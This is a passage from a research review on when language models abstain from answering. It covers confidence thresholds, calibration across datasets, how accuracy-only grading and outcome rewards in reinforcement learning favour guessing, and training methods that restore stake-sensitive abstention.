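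The conversion in the third step is essential. When Moon applied a 75% threshold to the raw P(True) scores, the score was −0.100, well below the score for never answering. The conversion requires questions with known answers. In a separate trial with the released OLMo 3, using 100 such questions was not enough to beat never answering at the 75% threshold, but using 200 produced a small gain.

Those questions also have to resemble the ones the model will face. Moon fitted the conversion curve on TriviaQA and applied it to PopQA, where the same raw score meant a lower chance of being right. At a threshold of 75%, the program released answers to 29% of the PopQA questions and scored −0.066, which implies that only about 52% of those answers were correct. The format line scored higher, at 0.005. A curve fitted on PopQA gave probabilities that were too low for TriviaQA, but the program still scored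 0.104 more than the format line at a threshold of 50%.

*SCOPE* (2026) found the same asymmetry in models that judge which of two answers is better. When researchers set a confidence cut-off on an easier collection to keep the error rate at or below 10%, then applied it to a harder one, the error rate reached up to 20%. In the reverse direction, the error rate was only 3.5% to 6.7%, so the cut-off withheld more judgements than necessary. In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026), a cut-off set on NQ Open, a collection of factual questions, was so strict for TriviaQA that the system answered none of its questions.

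A better judge of answers doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Terven and colleagues trained a separate version of Qwen3-14B to predict whether the original model's answers were correct. Compared with converted P(True) scores, this judge increased the share of TriviaQA questions answered from 20.2% to 30.9% across thresholds of 65% and 85%, and cut the share of answers that were wrong from 23.0% to 14.5%. On NQ-Open, without refitting, it still beat P(True) but scored lower than never answering would have.

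Cut-offs do sometimes transfer between datasets. *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (2026) set them on one collection of long factual texts, LongFact, and applied them to another, FactScore. Error rates stayed close to the targets, though the trade-off between errors and coverage was worse than on LongFact. Anyone using an external threshold therefore needs to check it on questions from its intended use, because success or failure on another dataset doesn't reliably predict how well it will work there.

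### Which results depend on the models and the grading

Moon's finding that models barely respond to a threshold applies most clearly to small models. The four flagship models that Kalai and colleagues tested abstained more as the threshold rose, and so did the four models, including GPT-4o, that Kumaran and colleagues instructed to use different thresholds. In all three model families where Moon compared two sizes, the larger model responded more to the threshold when the prompt supplied a probability. OLMo 2's score rose from 0.01 with 7 billion parameters to 0.25 with 32 billion. Moon's questions were also all short and factual. Moon varied the threshold only in Kalai and colleagues' wording, so a rule stated as points might have produced a different response.

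The 12 checkpoints are not independent tests, because they include three related versions from each family, and OLMo 2 and Tulu 3 had nearly the same post-training.

Another limitation is that abstentions are hard to count, because models often avoid answering without plainly saying so. Moon's main grader, a language model, judged each reply by its content. A simpler check counted a reply as an abstention only if its first sentence contained a phrase such as "I don't know". Without the format line, OLMo 2, Tulu 3 and SmolLM3 almost never abstained by this check, although the main grader found abstentions in 3% to 12% of their replies at the 75% threshold. Moon also labelled 240 of these replies by hand, with a Claude model as a second rater. The main grader agreed with the final labels on 97% of them, and the simpler check agreed on 84%.

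The effect of the format line holds under both methods because nearly all the abstentions it produced were explicit. The results of the consistency test depend more on the method. With the simpler check, reversals rose to between 32% and 54% for the OLMo 3 checkpoints but were at most 2.3% for the others.

The result on whether the models declined the right questions was the least stable. With the main grader, about seven more of every 100 withheld answers were correct than if P(True) had been used to select them at the same coverage. When Moon counted only questions where a model's answer had stayed the same between prompts, the difference fell to about one per 100. With the simpler check, only four checkpoints had enough abstentions to compare, and the difference for those four rose from about 10 per 100 to 30.

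Moon made these choices alone. Moon fixed the main hypotheses and tests before the main run and released the code and model outputs, so others can check the analysis. But the record of that plan is largely Moon's own, and Moon designed the comparisons with the external threshold after seeing the main results.

### What a test of abstention should report

Moon recommends that evaluations report how often a model abstains, whether its decisions follow the threshold, and how the questions it answers differ from those another method answers at the same coverage. These cases show why all three should be reported together, since a model can do well on one measure and fail another.

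| Case | Apparently good result | Result on another measure |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 32B, 75% threshold, no format line | Scored above never answering | Abstained on 40%, 36% and 37% of questions at thresholds of 50%, 75% and 90% |
| Released OLMo 3, 75% threshold, 200 questions from SimpleQA Verified | Abstained on 88% of the questions | All 24 of its answers were wrong |
| Llama 3 8B in *I-CALM*, with an invitation to say "I don't know" | Wrong answers fell from 68% to 12% of those given | Answered 0.2% of the questions and withheld 99% of the answers it would have got right |

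About 88% of OLMo 2 32B's answers were right, which is above a 75% threshold. If it kept answering the same questions under a 90% threshold, it would score slightly below zero. Its good score at 75% shows that its usual level of caution happened to suit that threshold.

To separate the effect of the threshold from that of the wording, a test should vary only the threshold in the prompt and include a version that offers abstention with no threshold. It should also estimate how much abstention ought to change. On Moon's questions, applying the threshold externally led to abstention on 54%, 83% and 96% as the threshold rose from 50% to 75% and 90%, so a nearly flat rate was a clear failure. Average rates can hide reversals on individual questions, so the test should report those too. Giving the model the probability shows whether it can apply the threshold at all.

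To judge whether a model declined the right questions, evaluators also need to know what it would have answered. *I-CALM*, for instance, asked for a best guess after each abstention.

Common summary scores can't replace these measures, because each assigns its own value to an abstention. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) points out that overall accuracy counts an abstention as a wrong answer, while the share of questions answered wrongly counts it as a correct one. Subtracting that share from overall accuracy scores an abstention halfway between a correct and a wrong answer. Accuracy on only the answered questions doesn't reflect how many the model declined. The paper recommends comparing error rates at the same coverage, meaning the same share of questions answered.

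A report should state what counts as an abstention and check the main results under a second definition. For one experimental reasoning model, OLMo 3 RL-Zero General, Moon's main grader counted 20% of replies as abstentions, while a simpler check counted 1%.

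## How training rewards answering over abstaining

In the experiments described so far, models often answered when abstaining would have scored better. One explanation is that developers train and grade them on tests where abstaining never scores better. Kalai and colleagues make the fullest case for this explanation. The mathematical part of their argument is hard to dispute, but it doesn't establish that grading caused the models' behavior. The evidence on that question comes from comparing models before and after particular kinds of training.

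### A guess is never worse than "I don't know"

Most tests give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, so the error penalty and the answer threshold are both 0. An answer with probability p of being correct has an expected score of p, so even a 1% chance is worth 0.01 points on average, while "I don't know" always scores 0. Kalai and colleagues prove more generally that, whatever a test-taker believes about the right answer, some guess has a higher expected score than abstaining.

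Suppose a model knows the answers to 60 out of 100 questions and has a 10% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. With one point per correct answer, it scores 60 if it abstains on the other 40. If it guesses, it scores 64 and gives 36 wrong answers on average. If each wrong answer also lost a point, guessing would lower its average score to 28.

Two OpenAI models from 2025 show the same pattern on the SimpleQA questions. The prompts stated no scoring rule, and the figures in the last two columns include a penalty applied afterwards.

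| Model | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Points per 100 questions, L = 0 | Points per 100 questions, L = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | 20.6 | −56.2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | 16.0 | −4.8 |

o4-mini beats GPT-5-mini on accuracy alone, although it makes almost four times as many errors. A penalty of more than about 0.08 points per error would reverse the order. Telling the models to guess if unsure also reversed it, with GPT-5-mini getting 21.8% right and o4-mini 20.2%. This shows that o4-mini led without a stated rule because it guessed more often.

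Kalai and colleagues also checked how ten influential tests score "I don't know". The tests came from four leaderboards: the main one from HELM, a Stanford evaluation project; the Open LLM Leaderboard; and those for SWE-bench, a programming test, and Humanity's Last Exam. Nine of the ten give essentially no credit for "I don't know". The exception is WildBench, in which a model grades replies to real user requests on a ten-point scale. Under its grading instructions, a reply that doesn't help the user gets 3 or 4 and a fair reply with factual errors gets 5 or 6, so an invented answer can still outscore an honest "I don't know".

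The survey describes leaderboards as of mid-2025 and covers only the most prominent tests. HELM's safety leaderboard, for instance, includes a test of social bias in which "I don't know" is often the correct answer. Artificial Analysis now counts the hallucination rate as well as accuracy in its overall ranking.

### Why there are errors to hide

Grading can encourage guessing only if models have gaps in their knowledge, and pretraining makes such gaps unavoidable. In training text, a person's name and "was born on" are almost always followed by a date, so a model that imitates this text will supply a date even for someone whose birthday it never saw. Only one of the 365 possible dates is correct.

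Kalai and colleagues estimate the size of the gap from facts that appear exactly once in the training data. The method goes back to Alan Turing. If many items in a sample appear only once, the sample probably missed many more. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a calibrated pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. It will rarely be wrong about Einstein's, which appears many times. The proof assumes that the training text has no errors and that the facts follow no pattern, so real error rates could well be higher.

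This result applies to pretrained models. Post-training could in principle replace the invented dates with "I don't know", since a model that always abstains makes no errors. Kalai and colleagues argue that it hasn't fully done so because of how models are graded.

### Direct and indirect pressure

Right-or-wrong grading can influence a model directly, as the reward in reinforcement learning, or indirectly, when developers use benchmark scores to choose between model versions, datasets or training methods.

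Kalai and colleagues mostly argue that training rewards answering indirectly, by giving developers an incentive to choose methods that raise accuracy. When no scoring rule was stated, their check for agreement between two answers reduced errors in all four flagship models but also lowered accuracy, so a developer who went by accuracy would reject it. They did not study how any developer chose. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini after o4-mini even though GPT-5-mini had lower accuracy on SimpleQA, so accuracy on such tests doesn't always determine which model a developer releases.

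Ravikumar's position paper *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) discusses the direct route and argues that an outcome reward with no credit for abstaining selects against abstention throughout training. The two routes can also coincide, because developers use the GSM8K maths problems for both benchmarking and training.

How the selection works is clearest in Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common method of reinforcement learning. It compares a group of attempts at the same problem, and strengthens or weakens each one according to its advantage:

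(reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a problem. Two are correct, five are wrong and one is "I don't know". Correct attempts earn a reward of 1 and the rest earn 0, so the average reward is 0.25. Each correct attempt has an advantage of about 1.73, and each of the other six has one of −0.58. The seven attempts that gave an answer have an average advantage of about 0.08, compared with −0.58 for the abstention, so training favours answering over abstaining.

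An outcome reward gives a wrong number and a refusal the same advantage, so it favors answering only because some answers are right. Ravikumar therefore goes too far in writing that this selects for numerical answers "whether or not they are correct". If all eight attempts at a problem fail, every reward is 0 and training on that problem favors neither answering nor abstaining. The reward thus discourages abstention on problems the model can sometimes solve, and it gives no reason to abstain on hopeless ones. This can explain why models answer questions they have no chance of getting right only if the habit of answering spreads from the first kind of problem to the second.

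### Abstention before and after reinforcement learning

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, tested whether reinforcement finetuning makes models less likely to abstain. They trained four small open models, three from the Qwen2.5 family and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, on about 40,000 competition maths problems. A correct answer earned a reward of 1 and anything else earned 0. They then tested the models on three sets of unanswerable questions: maths word problems from the UMWP collection, competition problems that another model had made unsolvable, and factual questions such as where all aliens are located. Each question came with an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know.

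Abstention fell for every model on every set. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct abstained on 30% of the UMWP questions before training and 8% afterwards. The other three models ended at 1% or less.

A before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of the reward from that of more maths training. But the researchers also ran the same training with a tenth of the problems replaced by unsolvable versions, on which only "I don't know" earned the point. Three of the four models then abstained on at least 70% of the questions in each set. The two runs differed only in those problems and the answers rewarded on them, so this is causal evidence that the reward matters. In the run without unsolvable problems, abstention also fell on factual questions, although the training contained only maths.

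Most of the models' tendency to answer came from something other than this training, since before it began they abstained on no more than about a fifth of the unanswerable questions on average. The scoring also limits what the experiment can explain, because it counted only the exact phrase "I don't know", given as the final answer, as an abstention. A reply that pointed out the missing information in other words counted as an attempt.

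Ravikumar supports the argument with Yin and colleagues' study of tool hallucination, which is when a model calls a tool it doesn't have, such as a search function. Reinforcement learning on GSM8K made this more common, even though the training involved no tools. However, Yin and colleagues found the same effect when they used a prompt to turn on a model's reasoning, so the effect doesn't require further training with an outcome reward. Turning on reasoning may still have brought out habits from the model's earlier training.

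Ravikumar accepts that training for honesty has narrowed the gap in released models. He also says his argument would be refuted if a single remedy, involving no form of abstention, fixed tool hallucination, the loss of abstention in reasoning models and a problem with censored text all at once. This would test the proposed cure, so a better test of the cause is to change only the reward, as Shi and colleagues did.

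### What the 24% drop rests on

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) is the most widely cited evidence that reasoning training harms abstention. Its 20 datasets contain more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. Some have no known answer, some rest on a false premise, and others omit essential information, such as a dog's weight in a question about its prednisone dose. Kirichenko and colleagues tested 20 models and reported that reasoning training lowered abstention by 24% on average.

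That average comes from two pairs of models:

| Reasoning model | Compared with |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B | Llama 3.3 70B Instruct |
| s1.1 32B | Qwen 2.5 32B Instruct |

Within each pair, the reasoning model is a further-trained version of the other, which rules out differences in size or pretraining. But both reasoning models learned by imitating reasoning written by DeepSeek R1, not from an outcome reward. R1 is a larger model that had gone through reinforcement learning, and they may have copied its readiness to answer along with its reasoning. The 24% is therefore evidence about training on examples of reasoning, and only indirectly about outcome rewards.

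In the same paper, Kirichenko and colleagues also tested versions of Tulu 3 saved after each stage of post-training. Fine-tuning on examples and preference training both tended to raise abstention. The last stage, reinforcement learning with an outcome reward on maths and checkable instructions, lowered it. Abstention on questions with missing context, however, had already dropped sharply during fine-tuning, which the researchers suggest happened because the examples included few such questions. Each stage introduced new data as well as a new method, so the method alone may not explain the changes.

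Kirichenko and colleagues also varied how long s1.1 could reason, from 512 to 4,096 tokens, before they made it answer. Longer reasoning improved accuracy but not abstention, which stayed level on one set of maths problems and worsened on another. The results for OpenAI's o1 were mixed. The reasoning often expressed doubt, yet the final answer was definite. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise found that reasoning models register internally that a problem can't be solved, but their answers don't indicate this.

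### Reasoning that continues after finding the gap

*Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) compared reasoning models with people. The analysis included 83 participants, who each judged six questions "Answerable" or "Not definitively answerable" and then gave either an answer or the missing information. The questions came from AbstentionBench and QuestBench, which removes one quantity from grade-school maths problems.

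People recognised unanswerable questions well above chance and spent about as long on them as on answerable ones. All seven reasoning models, which had 4 to 32 billion parameters, abstained less reliably than people. The models also wrote at least as much reasoning on unanswerable questions as on answerable ones.

People had an easier task in one respect, because they had seen examples of both kinds of question and only had to choose between two labels, whereas the models had to produce an abstention in free text. However, the models' prompt included a warning that information might be missing and an instruction to abstain and stop reasoning as soon as possible if it was.

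Tsvilodub and colleagues also compared reasoning models with versions that had no reasoning training. The versions without it were generally better at abstaining on unanswerable questions than at solving answerable ones, while the reasoning models showed the opposite pattern. The researchers attribute this gap to reasoning training, but these were released models that could differ in other parts of their training too.

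To find where the reasoning went wrong, the researchers had another model mark each sentence that mentioned missing information. The first such sentence came within about the first quarter of the reasoning, which then continued. The tested model may not yet have concluded that the information was missing, so some of the later reasoning may have been a reasonable check. But in many of the failures the researchers read, the tested model then invented a plausible number and calculated with it.

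Their proposed reward, called SURE, discourages this. It combines the outcome with a deduction for reasoning past the point where the model first notices the gap:

0.5 + 0.5 × outcome − 0.5 × (n − k)/n.

The reward is the average of the outcome and k/n. The outcome is 1 for a correct answer or a justified abstention and 0 otherwise, n is the number of sentences in the reasoning, and k is the position of the first sentence that mentions missing information. A model that first mentions missing information in sentence 5 and abstains after sentence 6 earns about 0.92. If it continues to sentence 20, it earns 0.625 for abstaining and 0.125 for answering anyway.

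The researchers trained four small reasoning models with this reward. Abstention on unanswerable questions rose by 14.7% on average, reasoning became 44% shorter, and accuracy on answerable questions fell by about three percentage points. For comparison, they also trained the models with a reward for the outcome alone and with one that penalized length in general. All three rewards improved abstention, but the general length penalty reduced accuracy on answerable questions by nine points.

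With the outcome-only reward, the models abstained more. About 60% of the training questions were unanswerable, and abstaining on those counted as correct. Outcome rewards therefore don't inherently teach models to answer everything; it depends on whether abstaining can ever be the correct outcome. The result also counts against the idea that long reasoning prevents abstention, because the models' reasoning on unanswerable questions was nearly as long as before, at 1,170 tokens compared with 1,261.

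### More confident errors on answerable questions

Post-training also changes how models handle questions that do have answers. *The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared five pretrained models with their post-trained versions on about 22,000 factual questions. It measured confidence as the average probability a model gave to the tokens of its answer, and counted the errors each model made with at least 95% confidence. The last two columns of the table, calculated from the paper's counts, show the share of answers at that confidence level that were wrong.

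| Model | Confident errors, pretrained | Confident errors, post-trained | Wrong among confident answers, pretrained | Wrong among confident answers, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 97 | 1,366 | 3.9% | 24.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 50 | 1,768 | 2.6% | 25.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38 | 596 | 2.6% | 10.7% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 56 | 560 | 3.2% | 10.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 104 | 2,061 | 3.7% | 23.5% |

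Confident errors became 10 to 35 times as common after post-training. This was partly because the post-trained models gave confident answers more often, including correct ones, but those answers also became less trustworthy. At an error penalty of 19, which corresponds to a threshold of 95%, someone who accepted only answers with at least 95% confidence would have gained points with every pretrained model and lost points with every post-trained one.

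Huang and colleagues attribute most of the rise in confident errors after post-training to changes in the models' weights rather than to the chat format they normally receive questions in. Their test is less decisive than they suggest. When they gave three post-trained models the same plain prompt as the pretrained versions, confident errors were still 4 to 14 times as common as before post-training, but only about half of the rise remained for Mistral-7B, a third for Qwen3-8B and 15% for Llama 3 8B. The rest depended on the chat format. Post-training may still be responsible for that part, since it teaches the models to use the format.

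These are again comparisons of released models, but two experiments that controlled the training show that the method matters. Huang and colleagues limited how far preference training could widen the gap between the scores of preferred and rejected answers, which cut Mistral-7B's confident errors by up to 35% compared with standard preference training. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) trained copies of Qwen3-4B-Instruct on the same data with different methods. Fine-tuning on examples produced confidence with an AUROC of 0.879 and a calibration error of only 0.034. Reinforcement learning improved accuracy but left the AUROC about the same, at 0.809, and preference training followed a similar pattern.

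### Overconfidence rose, but so did scores

In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon found that models got better at following a scoring rule from fine-tuning to preference training, although they might be expected to get worse if post-training makes them more confident in their errors. The table shows overconfidence, abstention and scores for each of the four model families after fine-tuning, after preference training and at release. Overconfidence is the average probability a model gave to its chosen option on multiple-choice questions, minus its accuracy. Abstention and scores come from short factual questions with an error penalty of 3.

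| Model family | Overconfidence | Abstained | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.184, 0.262, 0.271 | 48%, 70%, 70% | −0.79, −0.28, −0.23 |
| Tulu 3 8B | 0.189, 0.252, 0.274 | 5%, 6%, 5% | −0.58, −0.42, −0.48 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.103, 0.238, 0.271 | 3%, 3%, 5% | −0.92, −0.80, −0.80 |
| SmolLM3 3B | 0.160, 0.254, 0.230 | 7%, 12%, 10% | −1.08, −0.94, −0.88 |

From fine-tuning to preference training, overconfidence rose by 0.093 on average, while accuracy on the multiple-choice questions fell by only half a percentage point. The score still improved in all four model families, but every version would have scored higher by always abstaining.

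Only two of the four model families, OLMo 3 and SmolLM3, improved by abstaining more. The scores and abstention rates imply that OLMo 3's wrong answers fell from about a third of the questions to about 15%, while its correct answers fell only from about 19% to 16%. SmolLM3 also replaced some wrong answers with abstentions. Tulu 3 and OLMo 2 abstained about as often as before but gave roughly three more correct answers per 100 questions.

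Preference training increased overconfidence mostly by inflating the models' probabilities, and it did little to change how well those probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones. After Moon rescaled each version's probabilities with a single adjustment, calibration error and AUROC differed very little between the two stages. A program that applied a threshold to the unadjusted probabilities would accept too many wrong answers, but the models' own decisions to abstain evidently didn't depend on those probabilities in the same way.

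Moon calls these comparisons observational because each stage brought new data as well as a new method. They still conflict with the claim that each step of post-training pushes models towards answering. Kirichenko and colleagues likewise found that preference training mostly increased how often Tulu 3 abstained on unanswerable questions.

### From unanswerable questions to costly mistakes

The evidence that training lowers abstention comes mainly from unanswerable questions. Abstaining on those is right whatever the penalty for a wrong answer, and a model only has to detect that something is missing. When a question has an answer but a mistake would be serious, the model must compare its chance of being right with a threshold that depends on the stakes. Training could weaken one of these abilities without affecting the other.

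Moon's figures for the released models offer a partial check. OLMo 3, OLMo 2 and Tulu 3 all went through reinforcement learning with an outcome reward after preference training. That stage lowered Tulu 3's abstention on unanswerable questions. On Moon's answerable questions, Tulu 3's abstention rate fell only from 6% to 5%, but it had little room to fall. OLMo 3's rate stayed at 70%, so in that family at least, the last stage did not make the model answer more of the questions it had been declining.

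Tsvilodub and colleagues varied how important a task was. People could earn a larger bonus on some questions, and on those they took longer and were somewhat more accurate, mainly when the question had an answer. When a prompt told the original reasoning models that the task was very important, they wrote about 290 more tokens of reasoning on unanswerable questions and 160 more on answerable ones. Both changes made success more valuable without increasing the penalty for a mistake, which is a reason to work harder on a question but not to require more confidence before answering it.

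## Whether further training makes models abstain according to the stakes

Further training can help show whether models lack the ability to abstain according to the stakes or have it but don't use it. The main clues are how much training it takes to change their behaviour and whether they then adjust to new penalties.

### Noticing missing information and answering anyway

Tsvilodub and colleagues found that reasoning models can notice that a necessary fact is missing and still answer. In *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2026) separated this failure from not noticing at all. They had a second language model judge from the reasoning whether the first had recognised that something was missing, and they checked these judgements against human ones. The detection-to-abstention gap is the difference between how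 often a model notices the problem and how often it abstains.

The researchers first tried ordinary reinforcement learning on problems with missing information. Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking's abstention rate rose from 21.1% to 63.6%, and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B's rose from 18.6% to 52.7%. But the trained models noticed the missing information in 77.8% and 64.7% of cases, respectively. If they abstained only when they noticed it, they still answered nearly a fifth of the questions where they had noticed it. Besides getting the models to act on what they already noticed, training made them notice missing information more often.

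Gu and colleagues tried to close the gap with a method called Judge-Then-Solve. The model first checks whether the question contains enough information and writes "answerable" or "unanswerable". If it writes "unanswerable", it must stop reasoning and abstain. The researchers taught this format with examples, then used reinforcement learning to reward replies that matched the initial judgement and handled the question correctly. The trained models abstained in nearly every case where they noticed missing information.

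This reward doesn't train models to be cautious about difficult questions. On a complete question, a reply consistent with the model's initial judgement earns 2 points for a correct answer, 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for abstaining, ignoring small adjustments for format and length. A model that can't solve a problem therefore still gains by guessing, unless it estimates that the problem is more likely than not to be incomplete.

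### Ten updates on one prompt

Two of the same researchers later found that far less training could have a similar effect. Li and Gu (2026), in *AbstentionOPSD*, used one arithmetic problem about the cost of a 36-minute payphone call. The problem says that the rate drops to 20 cents a minute after the sixteenth minute, but not what the rate is before that. They trained a model to behave as it already did when a prompt reminded it that it could abstain:

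1. They made two copies of the model. One copy, the student, saw only the payphone problem and wrote 32 attempts at it.
2. The other copy, the teacher, saw the same problem after a two-sentence reminder to answer if the information was sufficient and abstain if it wasn't. At each point in the student's attempts, the teacher gave its own probabilities for the next token.
3. The training moved the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. The researchers repeated the process for ten updates, leaving the teacher unchanged.

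The student never saw a correct answer or a label marking the problem as unanswerable. Li and Gu then tested it without the reminder on 744 questions in maths, history and science. For comparison, they trained other copies the same way on about 1,100 different prompts.

| Model | Abstained on unanswerable questions: original | With reminder | Trained on about 1,100 prompts | Trained on one prompt | Correct on answerable questions: original | Trained on one prompt |
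|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 53.5% | 69.6% | 67.1% | 64.1% | 84.7% | 83.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 47.0% | 74.8% | 76.7% | 86.1% | 90.6% | 87.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 47.8% | 78.7% | 79.0% | 85.9% | 92.1% | 89.1% |

Ten updates on a payphone problem can't have taught the models what a history or science question needs to be answerable. The models must already have been able to recognise missing information, and the training made them act on it. The reminder's effect also supports this, since the reminder gave no information about any particular question. The two larger models abstained on only about 3% of the answerable questions, so the training didn't just make them abstain indiscriminately.

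The models' reasoning supports this interpretation. Before training, when Qwen3-4B wrote that a premise was missing, it still invented an answer more than 40% of the time. Training made this nearly ten times rarer, while tests of the model's internal activity suggested that its ability to detect missing premises had not changed. However, some of the improvement may simply come from shorter reasoning. The test counted a reply as a failure if the model never finished reasoning, and training cut the average length of Qwen3-4B's reasoning on unanswerable questions by more than half.

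The gain from training on the payphone problem depended on its missing fact. When the researchers restored the initial rate to the problem and trained Qwen3-4B on that version, the model abstained on 45.8% of the unanswerable questions, about the same as before training. Five prompts that lacked information but involved no maths raised abstention to 77% on average. One complete maths problem also raised it, to 61%, so a missing fact doesn't explain every gain.

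The payphone problem was an unusually good choice. Li and Gu propose choosing prompts on which the student and teacher disagree most, but the payphone problem ranked only 541st of 599 by that measure. They also trained Qwen3-4B separately on six other prompts from the same collection. Four brought abstention on unanswerable questions to between 80% and 83%, while the two on which the student and teacher disagreed least had almost no effect. Many single prompts may therefore work, but not all.

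Neither study stated a penalty for mistakes, so neither tested whether the models could adjust their caution to the stakes.

### From stated thresholds to stated confidence

The most direct way to train a model to abstain according to the stakes is to state a confidence threshold in the prompt and set the penalty for errors to match. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) first tried this in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*. (*Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* is by a different team.) For each maths problem, they chose a threshold t at random between 0 and 1 and stated it in the prompt. Qwen3-4B-Instruct earned 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for abstaining, and lost t/(1 − t) points for an error.

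The model became more cautious, but its caution hardly depended on the threshold t. It abstained too often when t was 0 and guessing carried no penalty, but gave some wrong answers when t was 1. The researchers concluded that random thresholds made the reward too noisy for the model to learn a consistent strategy.

They then removed the threshold t from the prompt. The model gave an answer and a confidence p, and a separate rule accepted the answer if p was at least t. The training reward was the average score this rule would earn across all thresholds.

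To calculate it, they rescaled the scores so that the penalty could not become infinite as t approached 1. A correct answer scored 1, an error −1 and an abstention 2t − 1. If the answer's true chance of being correct is q, answering has an expected score of 2q − 1, so it still pays exactly when q is greater than t. With all thresholds between 0 and 1 equally likely, the average has two parts:

- For thresholds up to p, the rule accepts the answer. This contributes p if the answer is correct and −p if it is wrong.
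- For thresholds above p, the rule abstains. Adding up 2t − 1 from p to 1 gives p − p².

The total is 2p − p² for a correct answer and −p² for a wrong one. If y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, both cases fit the formula

reward = y − (p − y)².

This reward is correctness minus the squared error in the stated confidence. Its expected value is highest when the stated confidence p equals the chance of being right q, where it is q². If a model has a 70% chance of being right, its expected reward is 0.49 if it states 70% but 0.40 if it states 100%. Because q² rises with q, answering correctly more often also increases the expected reward. An earlier training method called RLCR used the same reward, and the derivation shows that it suits a user whose threshold could be anything.

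Wu and colleagues trained the model only on maths, then tested it on BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard maths problems, and on SimpleQA's factual questions. The table's last column, calculated from their published figures, shows the average score at an error penalty of 1 if answers with less than 50% confidence count as abstentions.

| Questions and model | Accuracy | AUROC | Calibration error | Score at L = 1 |
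|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeyondAIME: original Qwen3-4B | 29.1% | 0.715 | 0.632 | −0.37 |
| BeyondAIME: trained on correctness only | 36.1% | 0.786 | 0.560 | −0.25 |
| BeyondAIME: trained with the averaged reward | 39.5% | 0.902 | 0.177 | 0.18 |
| BeyondAIME: GPT-5 | 68.0% | 0.706 | 0.160 | 0.40 |
| SimpleQA: original Qwen3-4B | 6.2% | 0.561 | 0.821 | −0.80 |
| SimpleQA: trained with the averaged reward | 5.8% | 0.704 | 0.459 | −0.40 |

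On maths, training with the averaged reward raised the model's score from well below the always-abstain baseline to above it, without reducing accuracy. The model's confidence also separated right answers from wrong ones better than GPT-5's did, although GPT-5 scored higher because it solved more problems.

Wu and colleagues say the SimpleQA results prove that models can learn calibration independently of factual knowledge. The improvement in AUROC supports this, because maths training is unlikely to have taught the model which of its answers about obscure facts were right. The training may have made it easier for the model to express a signal it already had. But the skill transferred only in part. The model was still so overconfident on SimpleQA that someone who accepted its answers at 50% confidence would have done much worse than someone who ignored them all.

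The averaged reward also does not show whether a model can follow a threshold itself. The model only has to supply a confidence figure, and the separate rule compares that figure with the threshold, as with the external thresholds described earlier.

### A separate model for each penalty

In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) trained a separate model for each penalty, so each had only one threshold. A model earned 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for "I don't know", and lost a fixed penalty for an error. The table shows the results for Qwen3.5-4B on the two hardest levels of MATH, a collection of competition problems.

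| Penalty in training | Correct | Abstained | Wrong | Accuracy when answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.5% | 0.1% | 11.4% | 88.6% |
| 1 | 87.6% | 6.1% | 6.3% | 93.3% |
| 2 | 85.8% | 8.2% | 6.1% | 93.4% |
| 5 | 81.8% | 13.0% | 5.2% | 94.0% |
| 10 | 62.9% | 34.4% | 2.8% | 95.8% |

The models tended to abstain on harder problems. The model trained with no penalty solved only 34% of the problems on which the penalty-1 model usually abstained, compared with 88.5% of all problems.

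The researchers also trained a single model to handle every penalty. Each prompt stated a penalty of 0, 1, 2, 5 or 10, chosen at random, and the reward applied that penalty. The model's abstention rate rose with the penalty, but by only 8 percentage points from the lowest to the highest, compared with 34 points across the separate models. A model trained at a constant penalty of 3.6, the average of the five, scored slightly higher than this single model.

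Mohamadi and colleagues explain why the single model might learn only one level of caution. If it ignores the penalty stated in the prompt, its average reward is the same as if the penalty for every error were 3.6 points. It can therefore do fairly well with one policy suited to the average penalty. To do better, it has to learn to adjust its caution to the stated penalty.

The published scores imply that the model would have gained very little by learning to adapt to the penalty. Using the matching model at each of the five penalties gives an average score of 0.682, compared with 0.654 for using the penalty-2 model every time. The gain is only about 0.03 points per problem because the models solved most of the problems. The weak response may therefore reflect the small incentive more than the limits of what the model could learn. Harder problems, on which the right policy changed more with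 the penalty, would have been a better test.

Each of the separate models saw only one penalty in its prompts during training, so it could learn a fixed degree of caution without reading the penalty. To score a model at other penalties, the researchers applied them to answers it had already given, so those scores don't show how it would respond to a different penalty in the prompt.

Mohamadi and colleagues conclude from their prompting tests and similar findings elsewhere that failing to abstain is "not a missing capability but an ingrained behavior". In those tests, eleven models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, never abstained on the 1,273 MedQA questions, even at a penalty of 100. But this result fits either explanation, because a model that couldn't weigh a penalty would also ignore it.

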